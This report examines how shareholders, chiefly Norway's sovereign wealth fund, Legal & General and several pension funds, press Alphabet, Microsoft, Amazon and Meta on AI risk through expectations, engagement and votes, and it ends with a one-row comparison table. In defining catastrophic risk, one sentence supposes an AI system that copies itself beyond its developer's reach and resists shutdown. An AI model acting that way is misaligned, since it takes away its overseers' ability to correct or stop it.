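# Investor expectations and shareholder proposals on AI risk at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

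## Who owns the AI companies and what shareholders can ask of them

A share in a company gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and, usually, a vote at its annual meeting. In recent years investors have used those votes, along with letters, private meetings and published statements, to press technology companies on the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of the pressure falls on Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram). All four trade on US stock exchanges and build or finance frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Most people with a pension own a little of each company.

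### Who holds the shares

Asset owners and asset managers hold much of the stock. Asset owners, such as pension funds, church endowments and sovereign wealth funds like Norway's, invest their own money or their beneficiaries' money. Asset managers invest for asset owners and ordinary savers for a fee, and often vote the shares too. An asset owner may therefore bear a loss without having a say in the vote. For example, a teachers' pension fund can publish firm views on AI while its index fund manager votes the other way with shares bought with the teachers' money, unless the pension fund has kept its voting rights or given instructions.

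The largest outside shareholders of all four companies are American index fund managers, chiefly Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street. An index fund buys every company in a market index in proportion to its size, so these managers hold the four companies without having chosen them individually. US rules require anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares to disclose the holding. *The Vanguard Group 13D and 13G filings for Microsoft Corporation* lists Vanguard's stake at the end of 2023 as 664.9 million shares, or 8.95% of the company, up from 8.62% a year before. That figure is almost three years old, though index holdings tend to change slowly. Thousands of smaller institutions and private individuals hold smaller stakes.

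The founders of Alphabet and Meta can outvote all other shareholders because these companies have dual-class shares, and the founders' class carries more votes per share than ordinary shares. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, is still a very large shareholder but gets only one vote per share. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

### What each company has in frontier AI

Alphabet develops the Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind and designs its own AI chips. It also owns a large stake in a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. After the listing, Google held 13.4% of Anthropic and Amazon held 14.6%, according to figures from Anthropic's final prospectus reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the stakes were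 worth about $147 billion and $161 billion.

Amazon sells its own Nova models, but its importance in frontier AI comes mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) described Amazon's cloud business as its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into more Anthropic shares. A cap currently limits conversion, but Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if all the notes converted. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power.

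Microsoft's main stake is in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's filing for the year to June 2026, Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI, a stake valued at $135 billion, and has paid in $11.9 billion. Microsoft records a much lower figure in its books because it uses the equity method, in which an investor records its share of the other company's gains and losses and ignores the market price. All its equity-method investments together were recorded at $12.0 billion in June 2026. OpenAI is also a major customer. It brought in $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox or Windows licensing (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

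Microsoft has hedged that bet by investing in Anthropic and beginning to train its own models. It committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on the investment in the quarter to June (Microsoft, 2026). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) introduced MAI-1 preview, the first foundation model the company had trained entirely in-house.

Meta relies on its own laboratories. Its best-known models are the Llama family, which it released for others to download and adapt.

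An investor in these companies therefore indirectly owns part of Anthropic and OpenAI. A fund with 1% of both Alphabet and Amazon indirectly held about $3 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price. That holding gave the fund no vote at Anthropic, and Alphabet and Amazon have none either because all their Anthropic shares are non-voting. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of its board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. An investor worried about Claude can still question Amazon or Google about their conduct as Anthropic's suppliers and resellers, but neither company can vote to change how Anthropic tests its models.

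### What a minority shareholder can do

No outside investor owns enough of these companies to give them orders. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, says that as a minority investor "we cannot direct companies to take action". Such investors can still put pressure on companies in six ways, listed roughly from the mildest to the most forceful.

The mildest step an investor can take is to publish expectations, which state how it wants the companies it owns to behave. These have no legal force, but when the investor later complains to a board, it can point to a standard it set in advance for every company in its portfolio.

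The next step is engagement, which means private meetings and letters. A large fund may speak to executives, specialists or the board, and it may set a goal for the talks, such as a new policy or fuller disclosure. Norges Bank Investment Management reports on its priority dialogues, but outsiders see only what an investor or company chooses to release. Engagement is therefore the hardest step to judge, because outsiders cannot tell whether a private meeting caused a later policy change.

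Votes on other shareholders' proposals are better documented. A shareholder proposal is a request, usually for a report or a policy, that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. It is normally advisory, so the board may ignore it even if it passes. The company publishes the vote totals, and many institutions also disclose their own votes, most of them after the meeting. Norges Bank Investment Management discloses its votes five days before each meeting and publishes its reasons whenever it opposes a proposal on a sustainability issue.

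An investor can also file its own proposal. At American companies, it does this under Rule 14a-8, the securities rule that requires a company to include qualifying proposals in its voting papers. Filing takes more work than voting and means criticizing the company publicly under the filer's own name, but it doesn't require much stock. A proposal on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting of 8 December 2026, led by an order of Catholic sisters, asks the company to assess whether its human rights checks catch customers who misuse its AI and cloud services. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement in support of the proposal, reports 56 filers who together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares. That is a tiny holding in a company that earned $133.7 billion in its last financial year. An earlier vote on the proposal, in 2025, drew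 over 26% support, so the size of the filers' holdings is a poor guide to how many votes they can attract.

Shareholders' right to file proposals is less secure than it was. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is moving to withdraw from overseeing these proposals, and that Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right at its own meetings through 2027.

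Voting against directors is stronger because a director can lose their seat. At Microsoft, a director needs a majority of the votes cast to be elected (Microsoft, 2025). The vote is public, but the reason for it is often unclear unless the shareholder explains. A vote against a committee chair may be an objection to the company's handling of AI or to executive pay. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have enough votes to keep any director they like, so an outside vote against the board is only a protest.

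Last, an investor can sell its shares. This is the only step that needs nobody else's agreement, but it ends the investor's influence, since the votes pass to the buyer, who may not care about AI risk. Index managers can hardly use this option, because a fund that promises to track the market has to hold its largest companies. Norges Bank Investment Management treats selling as a late resort, for cases where its goals go unmet and the financial risk hasn't fallen, and it publishes its divestments. Other investors often sell without announcing it, and the sale appears, if at all, as a smaller position in a later list of holdings.

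### The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

Most investors' texts on AI base their standards of conduct on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Norges Bank Investment Management, for example, lists them among the standards behind its expectations. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims have a claim to a remedy. Companies should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process for finding, preventing and accounting for their harm to people. What a company should do about a harm depends on its part in it. A company *causes* harm when its own actions produce it, as when its recruitment software rejects qualified women. It *contributes* when it helps or encourages someone else to do harm, for instance by tailoring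 a face-recognition system for a police force that it knows is hunting dissidents. Harm is *directly linked* to a company when a customer or supplier does it using the company's products or services, but without the company's help or encouragement, as when an army uses an ordinary cloud account for unlawful surveillance. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm should use whatever leverage it has over the party responsible. Small shareholders are usually only linked to harm done by the companies they own, which is why so many of their policies discuss leverage.

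### Present-day harm, catastrophic risk and three grades

Present-day harm here means harm that AI is already causing. Examples include a faked recording of a candidate that spreads through a social network before an election, and a screening tool that marks down job applicants because of their ethnicity. Mishra, in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, lists misinformation and discrimination among the subjects that shareholders have raised repeatedly, along with child safety, surveillance, targeted advertising and the use of personal data.

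Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. One example is a model that gives a small group the help it needs to make and release a lethal engineered virus. Another is an AI system that copies itself beyond its developer's reach, gathers money and computing power, and resists every attempt to shut it down. Catastrophic risk differs from present-day harm in scale as well as timing. An AI-guided strike that kills civilians in a war is a grave, present-day harm, but it falls outside this definition because it is not on that scale.

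An investor who raised catastrophic risk from AI at Google or Meta would be bringing up a subject that executives there have already discussed publicly, though they disagree about it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has collected their remarks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears for humanity's survival as "complete B.S." Mark Zuckerberg took concerns about biological weapons seriously but said Meta focused on the types of risk it could see today.

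Whether investors' own texts raise it depends on the wording, and three grades help to sort them. Catastrophic risk is *named* if a text mentions mass death, loss of human control or a danger of that order, or a specific route to one. It is *covered by general words* if the text never mentions it but uses language broad enough to include it. It is *absent* if the text confines itself to other matters. Here is an invented sentence for each:

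| Grade | Invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Named | "The board should report how it tests new models for the ability to help build biological weapons." |
| Covered by general words | "The company should identify and manage all serious risks to society from its AI." |
| Absent | "The company should report each year on its efforts to keep AI-generated falsehoods out of election coverage." |

A company that never tested its models for biological weapons risks would clearly fail the request in the top row. It would arguably fail the middle request too, but it could submit a long report on bias and privacy and claim to have complied, and the investor would have trouble proving otherwise. It could meet the bottom request in full.

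Shareholders approve only a proposal's resolved clause, the sentence that states the request. The supporting statement gives the filer's reasons. A filer can warn of human extinction in the supporting statement but ask only for a report on misinformation in the resolved clause, in which case the request does not cover catastrophic risk.

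## What Norway's sovereign wealth fund expects and how it acts on it

Norway saves its oil and gas income in the Government Pension Fund Global, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. Norges Bank Investment Management, part of the central bank, runs it under instructions from the Ministry of Finance to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. In this section, "the fund" means both the money and the people who manage it. In mid-2025 the fund owned 1.35% of Microsoft, worth $50 billion, and was the company's eighth-largest shareholder, according to Fouche and Adomaitis of Reuters. The fund publishes its votes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can compare what it asks of technology companies with how it votes at their meetings.

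### The August 2023 view on responsible AI

The fund set out its position on AI in August 2023, in a text of about a thousand words by its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, its chief governance and compliance officer, Carine Smith Ihenacho, and the corporate governance team. They expect AI to bring companies large gains but also "severe and uncharted risks" for the companies and the people their products affect. The dangers they name are harm to privacy, security, personal freedom and equal treatment, and large-scale misinformation, deception or manipulation.

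The fund discusses regulation at length. It argues that an investor with stakes in thousands of companies benefits from comprehensive rules because they settle who is liable for harm and make markets more predictable. It notes that many experts and companies have pointed to "an international oversight body as a suitable solution", but it doesn't say that it agrees or ask companies to support such a body. It asks them to deal "constructively and transparently" with regulators and standard setters, which a company could do while openly opposing international oversight.

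The fund expects every company that uses AI to act responsibly. It places a particular responsibility on companies that develop or own AI systems, and expects their precautions to be in proportion to the harm they could do. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all in this second group, of which the fund asks the most. Its requests fall under three headings.

The fund expects boards to be accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. Directors should weigh the competitive pressure to deploy AI against the risks, including risks to society, and they need enough expertise and resources for the job. They should also oversee written AI policies that follow recognised standards. Besides the UN Guiding Principles, the fund mentions two sets of guidelines agreed by governments, the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

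Transparency and explainability mean that a company can explain how it designed, trained and tested its AI systems, and how they "align with human values and intent". People should know when they are dealing with AI or looking at synthetic content. They should also learn how AI contributed to a decision about them and have access to a remedy. The fund wants companies to give trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators, the information they need to verify a system and assess its risks.

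The fund's most demanding requests concern risk management. It expects companies to identify and reduce risks to business, people and society, and to evaluate their systems' limits and the consequences of failure. Their processes should protect privacy, security and non-discrimination, and "ensure effective human oversight and control". If an AI system can pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes", the company should place additional controls on its development or deployment. The fund also expects independent parties to verify and regularly audit the systems, the guidelines and the risk management processes.

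Independent verification is the hardest of these requests to meet with documents alone, because it covers the AI systems themselves. A company that paid an auditor to confirm that it had an AI policy, but let no outsider examine its models, would not meet it. The passage on severe risks covers development as well as deployment, so a company can't wait until release to add its controls. But Tangen and Smith Ihenacho don't define a particularly severe risk, give an example of one, specify any controls, or set deadlines or penalties. Each company can therefore decide for itself whether any of its models poses such a risk, and an investor who disagreed would have little in the text to cite.

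### A view, and part of an expectation document

The fund doesn't give all its publications the same weight. It bases its dialogue with companies on its expectation documents. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Expectation documents* lists eight, on climate change, nature, human rights, children, consumers, staff management, corruption and tax, but none on AI. The 2023 text is one of the fund's "views", which Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment Government Pension Fund Global 2024* describes as "point-in-time opinions on topical issues".

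In practice the gap is narrower, because Norges Bank Investment Management put several of the same requests into *Consumer interests*, an expectation document it introduced in 2023. The section on data, privacy and AI asks companies to have AI policies, ensure human oversight and control, and be open about how they designed, trained and tested their systems. Companies should apply "additional controls and appropriate safeguards" to AI that can pose particularly severe risks to people or society. The document also asks them to guard against foreseeable misuse by third parties of any of their products, not only AI. For more on AI, the fund refers readers to the 2023 view.

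This version leaves out independent verification and the request to evaluate what happens if a system fails. In an endnote, the fund suggests what companies might report about data and AI: the number of verified human users, data breaches, requests to remove content, requests for information, and privacy complaints. A company could publish all of these figures without disclosing anything about how it tests its models.

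The fund also revised its human rights expectations in 2024. According to its summary, the revision added detail on conflict zones, due diligence and consultation with affected people; the summary doesn't mention AI. The fund doesn't seem to have replaced its 2023 view on AI. The views it published in 2024 covered sustainability ratings, corporate lobbying and sustainability reporting, and Norges Bank Investment Management's report for 2025 announces no new position on AI. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho wrote that the fund's approach was likely to evolve, but its main public statement on AI is now more than three years old.

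### What the fund has raised in meetings

AI became a common subject in the fund's company meetings in 2023. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment Government Pension Fund Global 2023* reports that it came up in 120 meetings in 2020, 173 in 2021, 177 in 2022 and 631 in 2023, about a fifth of that year's 3,298 meetings. These figures appear to cover any discussion of AI, so a meeting about how much a company could save with chatbots would count the same as one about safety.

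The fund shared its view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings in 2023. It then chose three subjects to pursue: harm to children online, AI in health care, and board oversight at companies that develop AI models. It also joined an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, and a World Economic Forum project on how investors should approach responsible AI.

A year later, Smith Ihenacho described the fund's conversations with technology companies in a Reuters interview carried by the Cyprus Mail. She said the fund spent most time on governance: "Is the board involved? Do you have a proper policy on AI?" She thought that boards in general had a lot to learn and that every board should know whether its company's use of AI was high or low risk, but she said the fund did not want to discourage AI. A board that couldn't answer her questions would be unlikely to catch a dangerous model,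 but a board could answer them well and still approve one, because the questions only cover how a company organises itself.

In 2024 the fund ran a formal programme of talks on responsible AI with 15 companies, some developers and some consumer companies that use AI. It sets four kinds of objective for such talks: understanding something, conveying a view, building a relationship, or having an impact, such as getting a company to carry out a human rights impact assessment. Norges Bank Investment Management said the AI talks focused on conveying its view, understanding how companies govern AI, and encouraging them to carry out due diligence and manage their risks. The fund can achieve the first two simply by holding a good meeting, so an objective it marks as "achieved" does not necessarily mean that a company changed anything.

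The record for 2025 is thinner. Norges Bank Investment Management breaks down that year's meetings on governance and sustainability by 21 topics, and AI isn't one of them. The talks may still have continued, since the 2024 table had no line for AI either, even though the 15-company programme took place that year. Conversations about AI may be counted under consumer interests, data privacy, human rights or one of the "other" categories. Without a separate figure, outsiders can't continue the count that the fund published for 2020 to 2023, or tell whether it pressed AI developers harder or more gently as their models improved.

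Meetings on consumer interests, the subject under which the fund files its AI expectations, fell from 157 in 2024 to 97 in 2025, and the companies involved fell from 20% of the equity portfolio by value to 8%. Meetings on data privacy, a related topic, fell from 25 to 16, and the companies involved from 12% of the portfolio to 3%. The fund held fewer meetings on governance and sustainability of every kind, but the companies it met still made up 61% of the portfolio, compared with 65% in 2024. It therefore probably raised consumer interests and privacy with fewer of its largest holdings, many of which are technology companies. These figures are weak evidence about AI, but they don't suggest that the fund is putting more pressure on companies over it.

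One of the three subjects from 2023 led to public guidance on how companies should report their effects on children's rights online. The fund developed it with UNICEF and launched it in 2025.

### How it decides on other shareholders' proposals

The fund may join groups of investors to share its views, but it makes its investment and voting decisions alone, and it stays out of coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers. It can therefore vote for a coalition's AI proposal, but it won't coordinate that vote with the coalition beforehand.

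The fund can still influence other shareholders because it announces its votes in advance. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, research by Ruediger Fahlenbrach, Nicolas Rudolf and Alexis Wegerich found that overall dissent rose by about 3 percentage points on average when the fund announced that it would vote against a proposal. Wegerich works for the fund. Announcing a vote in favour of a shareholder proposal may not have the same effect.

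For each sustainability proposal, the fund asks whether the topic is material (relevant to the company's value or risks), whether the proposal micromanages the company, and whether the company is already doing enough. Eivind Fliflet, who headed the environmental team in the fund's ownership department, told Reuters in 2024, in a story carried by ThePrint, that this analysis often led the fund to withhold support from proposals that "at first glance raise important topics".

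Under the ban on micromanagement, an AI safety proposal that told Amazon which tests to run on its models, and by what date, would risk failing as too prescriptive. A looser request for a report on AI risk would avoid that problem, but the company could answer that it already publishes such reports. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025) leaves room for "well-crafted shareholder proposals on material matters". A filer would have to request something the company has not already done, without prescribing it in too much detail.

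The fund voted on 472 sustainability proposals in 2024, but only 316 reached the ballot in 2025, a fall of a third. It also supported fewer of them, after backing about a third in both 2023 and 2024. Norges Bank Investment Management attributed this to declining quality and wrote that many proposals seemed misdirected or immaterial. Tangen (2026) told the Norwegian parliament in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* that a growing number of proposals asked companies to do less about climate and diversity. The totals cover every sustainability topic at all the companies in the fund's portfolio, so they don't show whether proposals on AI became rarer.

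The fund files proposals of its own only occasionally. It filed four in 2023 and three in 2024, all of them about climate.

### Its votes on AI at the four companies

Alphabet's meeting in June 2026 shows most fully how the fund votes on AI, because six of the shareholder proposals concerned AI or the data centres and cloud services behind it. The fund supported two. One, listed on the ballot as a report on customer data privacy, concerned the risks when governments use Google's cloud and AI. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, backed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that Zevin's Marcela Pinilla saw the fund's support as proof that the concern went beyond "Zevin and a handful of investors". The second proposal asked for an outside assessment of how Alphabet limits AI-generated misinformation, which fits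 the fund's 2023 request for independent verification.

Norges Bank Investment Management opposed the remaining four proposals, on emissions, water, training data and the duties of the board's audit committee. Its reason each time was that Alphabet did not appear to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk.

The vote on the audit committee proposal is the hardest to reconcile with the 2023 view. The proposal would have written oversight of AI risk into the committee's charter, and board accountability is the first thing Tangen and Smith Ihenacho ask for. The fund's published reason implies that it found Alphabet's existing oversight good enough, not that it considered the proposal too prescriptive.

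At Microsoft, the fund appears to have supported proposals for a report on AI-generated misinformation in both 2023 and 2024. This is an inference from the reason Norges Bank Investment Management published in both years, which is the one it gives for votes in favour. In 2024 the fund opposed a proposal for a report on the use of AI for oil and gas production because it did not consider the subject a material risk for the sector.

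The fund split its votes on human rights proposals in 2025. Fouche and Adomaitis reported that it would support a request for a report on operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. But it voted against a proposal for Microsoft to assess its human rights due diligence, according to Skjeseth's *Norway* (2025). Shareholders had filed that proposal after reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance. Less than six months later, the fund voted for an assessment of human rights due diligence at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*. It backed five of the ten shareholder proposals at Meta's meeting, including a request about the company's use of conversations with its AI chatbots for advertising, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026).

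| Meeting | Proposal | The fund's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For (inferred from its reason) |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For (inferred from its reason) |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI used for oil and gas production | Against: not material |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on operating in countries with human rights concerns | For |
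| Microsoft, December 2025 | Assessment of human rights due diligence | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on improper use of external data to develop AI | Against (inferred from its reason) |
| Meta, May 2026 | Assessment of chatbot data used for advertising | For |
| Meta, May 2026 | Assessment of human rights due diligence | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on customer data privacy, including government customers | For |
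| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI risk in the audit committee's charter | Against: no significant gaps |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on improper use of external data to develop AI | Against: no significant gaps |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on climate goals and AI's energy demand | Against: no significant gaps |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI development | Against: no significant gaps |
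| Microsoft, December 2026 | Assessment of human rights due diligence | Not confirmed |

The last row covers the next proposal that Microsoft's shareholders vote on, on 8 December. The fund announces its votes five days ahead, so its decision was due on 3 December. Its 2025 vote suggests it will vote against again, but its vote at Meta suggests it will support the proposal.

This record of votes is incomplete. It omits Amazon because the 2024 report gives only a total for that company. The fund voted against the board's recommendation on five Amazon resolutions that year, all listed under sustainability reporting, a heading that could cover AI or other subjects.

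In the table, the fund tends to support requests about misinformation, personal data and human rights, and to oppose those about training data, energy and the formal duties of the board. Its published reasons are standard paragraphs from its voting guidelines, and at Alphabet it used the same paragraph for both AI proposals it supported. These paragraphs show which rule the fund applied, but not what it found missing from Alphabet's reporting or why Microsoft's human rights checks satisfied it and Meta's did not. None of the proposals is specifically about testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the table gives no direct evidence of how the fund would vote on such a proposal.

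The fund also has not visibly used director elections to press these companies on AI. It supported all ten of Alphabet's nominees in 2026. At Microsoft in 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management voted against Satya Nadella because he was both chair and chief executive, a combination it opposes at most companies. At Meta, it withheld its vote from John Elkann over his attendance at board meetings.

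### Selling and excluding companies

The fund can divest from a company for financial or ethical reasons. Its managers decide on the financial divestments, which they call risk-based, and made 58 of them in 2025. They typically divest this way from smaller investments, so the approach is poorly suited to Microsoft, which was the fund's second-largest shareholding in mid-2025.

Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics examined companies and recommended whether to exclude them on ethical grounds, and the central bank's executive board decided. The guidelines ruled out certain products, including tobacco and some types of weapon, and allowed exclusion for conduct such as serious human rights violations or abuses in war, but they had no criterion for AI. A cloud company serving an army could have fallen under the wording on war. A company reckless with a dangerous model would have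 fallen, if anywhere, under "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms".

In November 2025 the government suspended new exclusions and appointed a committee to review the rules. In the meantime the bank may reverse old exclusions, but it cannot exclude a technology company on ethical grounds.

The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, in October 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from NHH, the Norwegian business school where one of the committee's members teaches, sets out the main proposals. When the Council on Ethics finds a risk of serious breaches, the bank should generally try to influence the company first and exclude it only if that fails. The Council would still assess the risk but would no longer recommend what to do about it, and that choice would pass to the bank.

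If the government adopts this, a large technology company would normally go through a period of talks before being excluded, and the institution responsible for the fund's returns would decide when the talks had failed. For AI, the outcome would then depend largely on those private talks.

### The fund's own stake in AI

The fund is an enthusiastic user of AI. Tangen told parliament in May 2026 that AI was "the most important development taking place in the world today". He said all 680 employees use it daily and more than half write code with it. Staff estimate that it has raised productivity by over 20%. The fund also uses language models to screen companies, on the day they enter its share portfolio, for links to forced labour, corruption or fraud.

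The fund has also profited from AI companies. Over five years it earned 1,614 billion kroner from the seven largest American technology companies, equal to about 7% of its total value in August 2026. Its ten largest shareholdings, seven of them in American technology companies, made up 21.3% of its shares at the end of 2025. Tangen said the fund had never been this concentrated.

When he discussed the dangers of AI in that statement, he mentioned attackers using it against the fund and the concentration of the fund's money in so few companies, but not what the fund expects of the companies that build it. In August he was blunter about the concentration. Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026) reports his warning that a fall in AI shares would drag down the whole market, and that a single problem could now cause heavy losses across much of the portfolio, whereas companies' troubles used to be separate.

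This exposure gives the fund a financial interest in both careful AI development and fast growth. A serious accident with one company's AI could lower the value of all the others, but a demand that slowed the companies down would cost the fund money long before any accident happened. The fund's interest in growth doesn't seem to have stopped it from objecting, since it opposed Alphabet's board on two AI proposals in 2026. But both were requests for a report or an assessment, and neither would have required Alphabet to delay or withhold a model.

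## Expectations from other investors and the guides that coalitions publish

Norway's fund publishes more about AI than most investors do, but many others now have a position. Sodali, a consultancy, reviewed 65 large investment managers for *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026). It found that 26 set out explicit expectations on AI governance in their voting guidelines or position papers, and another 15 describe talks with companies about AI. The remaining 24 apparently do neither.

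American investors lag behind European ones in publishing expectations on AI. None of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies in February 2026, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). Majority Action, a campaign group that files shareholder proposals itself, attributes this to political attacks on investors who weigh social and environmental issues, narrow interpretations of US managers' duties to their clients, and the lack of federal AI law. The largest outside shareholders of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are American index managers, so they are among the investors that have published the least about how they will vote on AI.

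### Legal & General

Legal & General's asset management arm, long known as LGIM, is one of Britain's largest managers. It published its expectations of technology companies on AI in October 2023, two months after Norway's fund published its view. The two texts cover mostly the same topics, but Legal & General's is shorter and more practical.

Legal & General wants each company to name a board member or committee accountable for AI, and to train the board on the company's own AI risks at least once a year. The board and the relevant business teams should be able to describe an AI system's inputs, processes and outputs. Customers should know when a service uses AI and have a reasonable way to complain or seek a remedy if it harms them. Legal & General also asks for safety assessments throughout a product's life, which should cover human rights and extend to the company's data sources and clients.

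An outsider can easily check some of this, such as whether a company has a named committee, but the Norwegian fund's request for "expertise and resources" in proportion to the risk is open to interpretation. On outside scrutiny, Legal & General asks for less than the Norwegian fund, which wants regular independent audits. Legal & General says only that companies with high-risk systems "should consider third-party assessments". It also asks them to identify those systems and describe "current or future" efforts to reduce the risk, so a company could comply by describing a plan.

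Legal & General hasn't said what it will do to a company that ignores its AI expectations, though it specifies penalties on other issues. Its *LGIM dials up engagement on nature, health and AI* (2024) reports voting sanctions against more than 100 companies that had no policy or programme on deforestation, and identifies 342 companies for sanctions over climate. It describes the AI expectations but attaches no sanction to them.

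Legal & General has so far relied on talks with companies and on votes for other shareholders' proposals. In 2024 it continued its discussions with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which its *Governance* describes as the four largest US technology companies building AI systems as products. That list leaves out Amazon, which also sells AI models. Legal & General also voted for a proposal at Microsoft about the data the company uses to train AI, according to Railpen's *Achieving effective AI governance*.

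### Pension funds that threaten a vote

Railpen manages more than £34 billion for over 350,000 members of British pension schemes, mostly railway workers. It calls itself a universal owner, an investor so diversified that damage one company does to the economy causes losses elsewhere in its portfolio. Its 2025 voting policy therefore covers harm to society as well as to the company: discrimination, misinformation, breaches of privacy, emissions and job losses.

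Railpen expects companies to act on AI in proportion to their exposure and their potential impact, with accountable boards, sound risk management and openness. If a company falls short and there is evidence of both "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance, Railpen "will consider a vote against the director deemed responsible for oversight". It will separately consider supporting shareholder proposals on AI, including those on human rights, misinformation and the workforce.

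San Francisco's pension fund for city employees and the Vermont Pension Investment Commission were the first US public pension funds to write board accountability for AI into their voting policies, according to Majority Action. Both want companies to disclose how the board oversees AI and how directors keep up with the technology. San Francisco also expects companies that develop or use AI to adopt strong internal rules that include ethical considerations. But it says it will generally not base votes on AI oversight unless poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders", in which case it will look for the directors responsible and may vote against them. Vermont may review the election of such directors case by case, also only after a material impact on shareholders.

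Suppose one of Meta's AI tools spread false claims that kept thousands of people from voting, but Meta's share price didn't move. Railpen could vote against the responsible director if it also judged the company's governance inadequate. San Francisco's and Vermont's policies would not trigger a vote against the director. All three funds wait for evidence of harm before they threaten a director. That makes sense for a biased hiring tool, which a company can withdraw and correct, but a vote at the next annual meeting would come too late to prevent an irreversible harm.

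Two larger American funds have preferred to ask questions. In 2025, the California State Teachers' Retirement System spoke to executives at 18 companies in retail, restaurants, health care and similar industries about how AI was affecting their workers. Connecticut's state pension funds are asking companies how they use AI and what it is doing to jobs. Neither effort is mainly about the companies that build the most capable models.

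### Other managers, and a Norwegian fund without an AI policy

Hermes, now part of the American asset manager Federated Hermes, published expectations on AI in 2019, well before the others. Its stewardship service, EOS, still holds companies to them. EOS at Federated Hermes (2025) expects companies to disclose what they use algorithms for, explain how the algorithms work, give users choices and eliminate unintended bias.

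A team at Federated Hermes that invests in small and medium-sized companies focuses its AI work on makers of application software, such as payroll or customer service programs for businesses. It argues that these companies decide how AI reaches ordinary users, and it finds their managers easier to meet. This may well be a good use of a smaller investor's time, but it means that some of the most developed stewardship on AI doesn't involve Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta.

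Royal London Asset Management published expectations in 2026 on the environmental and ethical effects of AI. According to Mondaq, Pensions UK, which represents British pension schemes, strengthened its voting recommendations on AI and cybersecurity for the 2026 season, partly because AI resolutions had multiplied the year before.

Folketrygdfondet, which manages Norway's smaller, domestic state pension fund, did not list AI as a topic when it updated its expectations of companies in December 2025, although AI was already a common subject for investors. Folketrygdfondet's *Updated Expectations for Portfolio Companies* (2025) lists strategy and finances, corruption, human and labour rights, climate, nature, pay, and the issuing of debt. A Nordic company that sold surveillance software could still come under Folketrygdfondet's *Human Rights and Labour Rights* (2025), which calls for specific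 assessments before a company signs new agreements or enters new business areas.

When a company falls short of its expectations, Folketrygdfondet gives it feedback, according to European Pensions' *Norway's Folketrygdfondet sets out updated ESG expectations*. If it votes against the board, it also sends a letter explaining why. It rarely votes against the board. Folketrygdfondet's *Ownership Report 2025* (2026) shows that it supported 97.4% of boards' proposals in 2025, and it normally sides with the board on shareholders' proposals too. It buys shares in the Nordic countries, so none of this applies directly to the four American companies, but its omission of AI shows that the policy of Norway's large international fund isn't a general policy of the Norwegian state as an investor.

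| Investor | Main requests on AI | Stated response if a company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Legal & General | Named board oversight, yearly training, safety assessments, disclosure | Continued talks; no sanction specific to AI |
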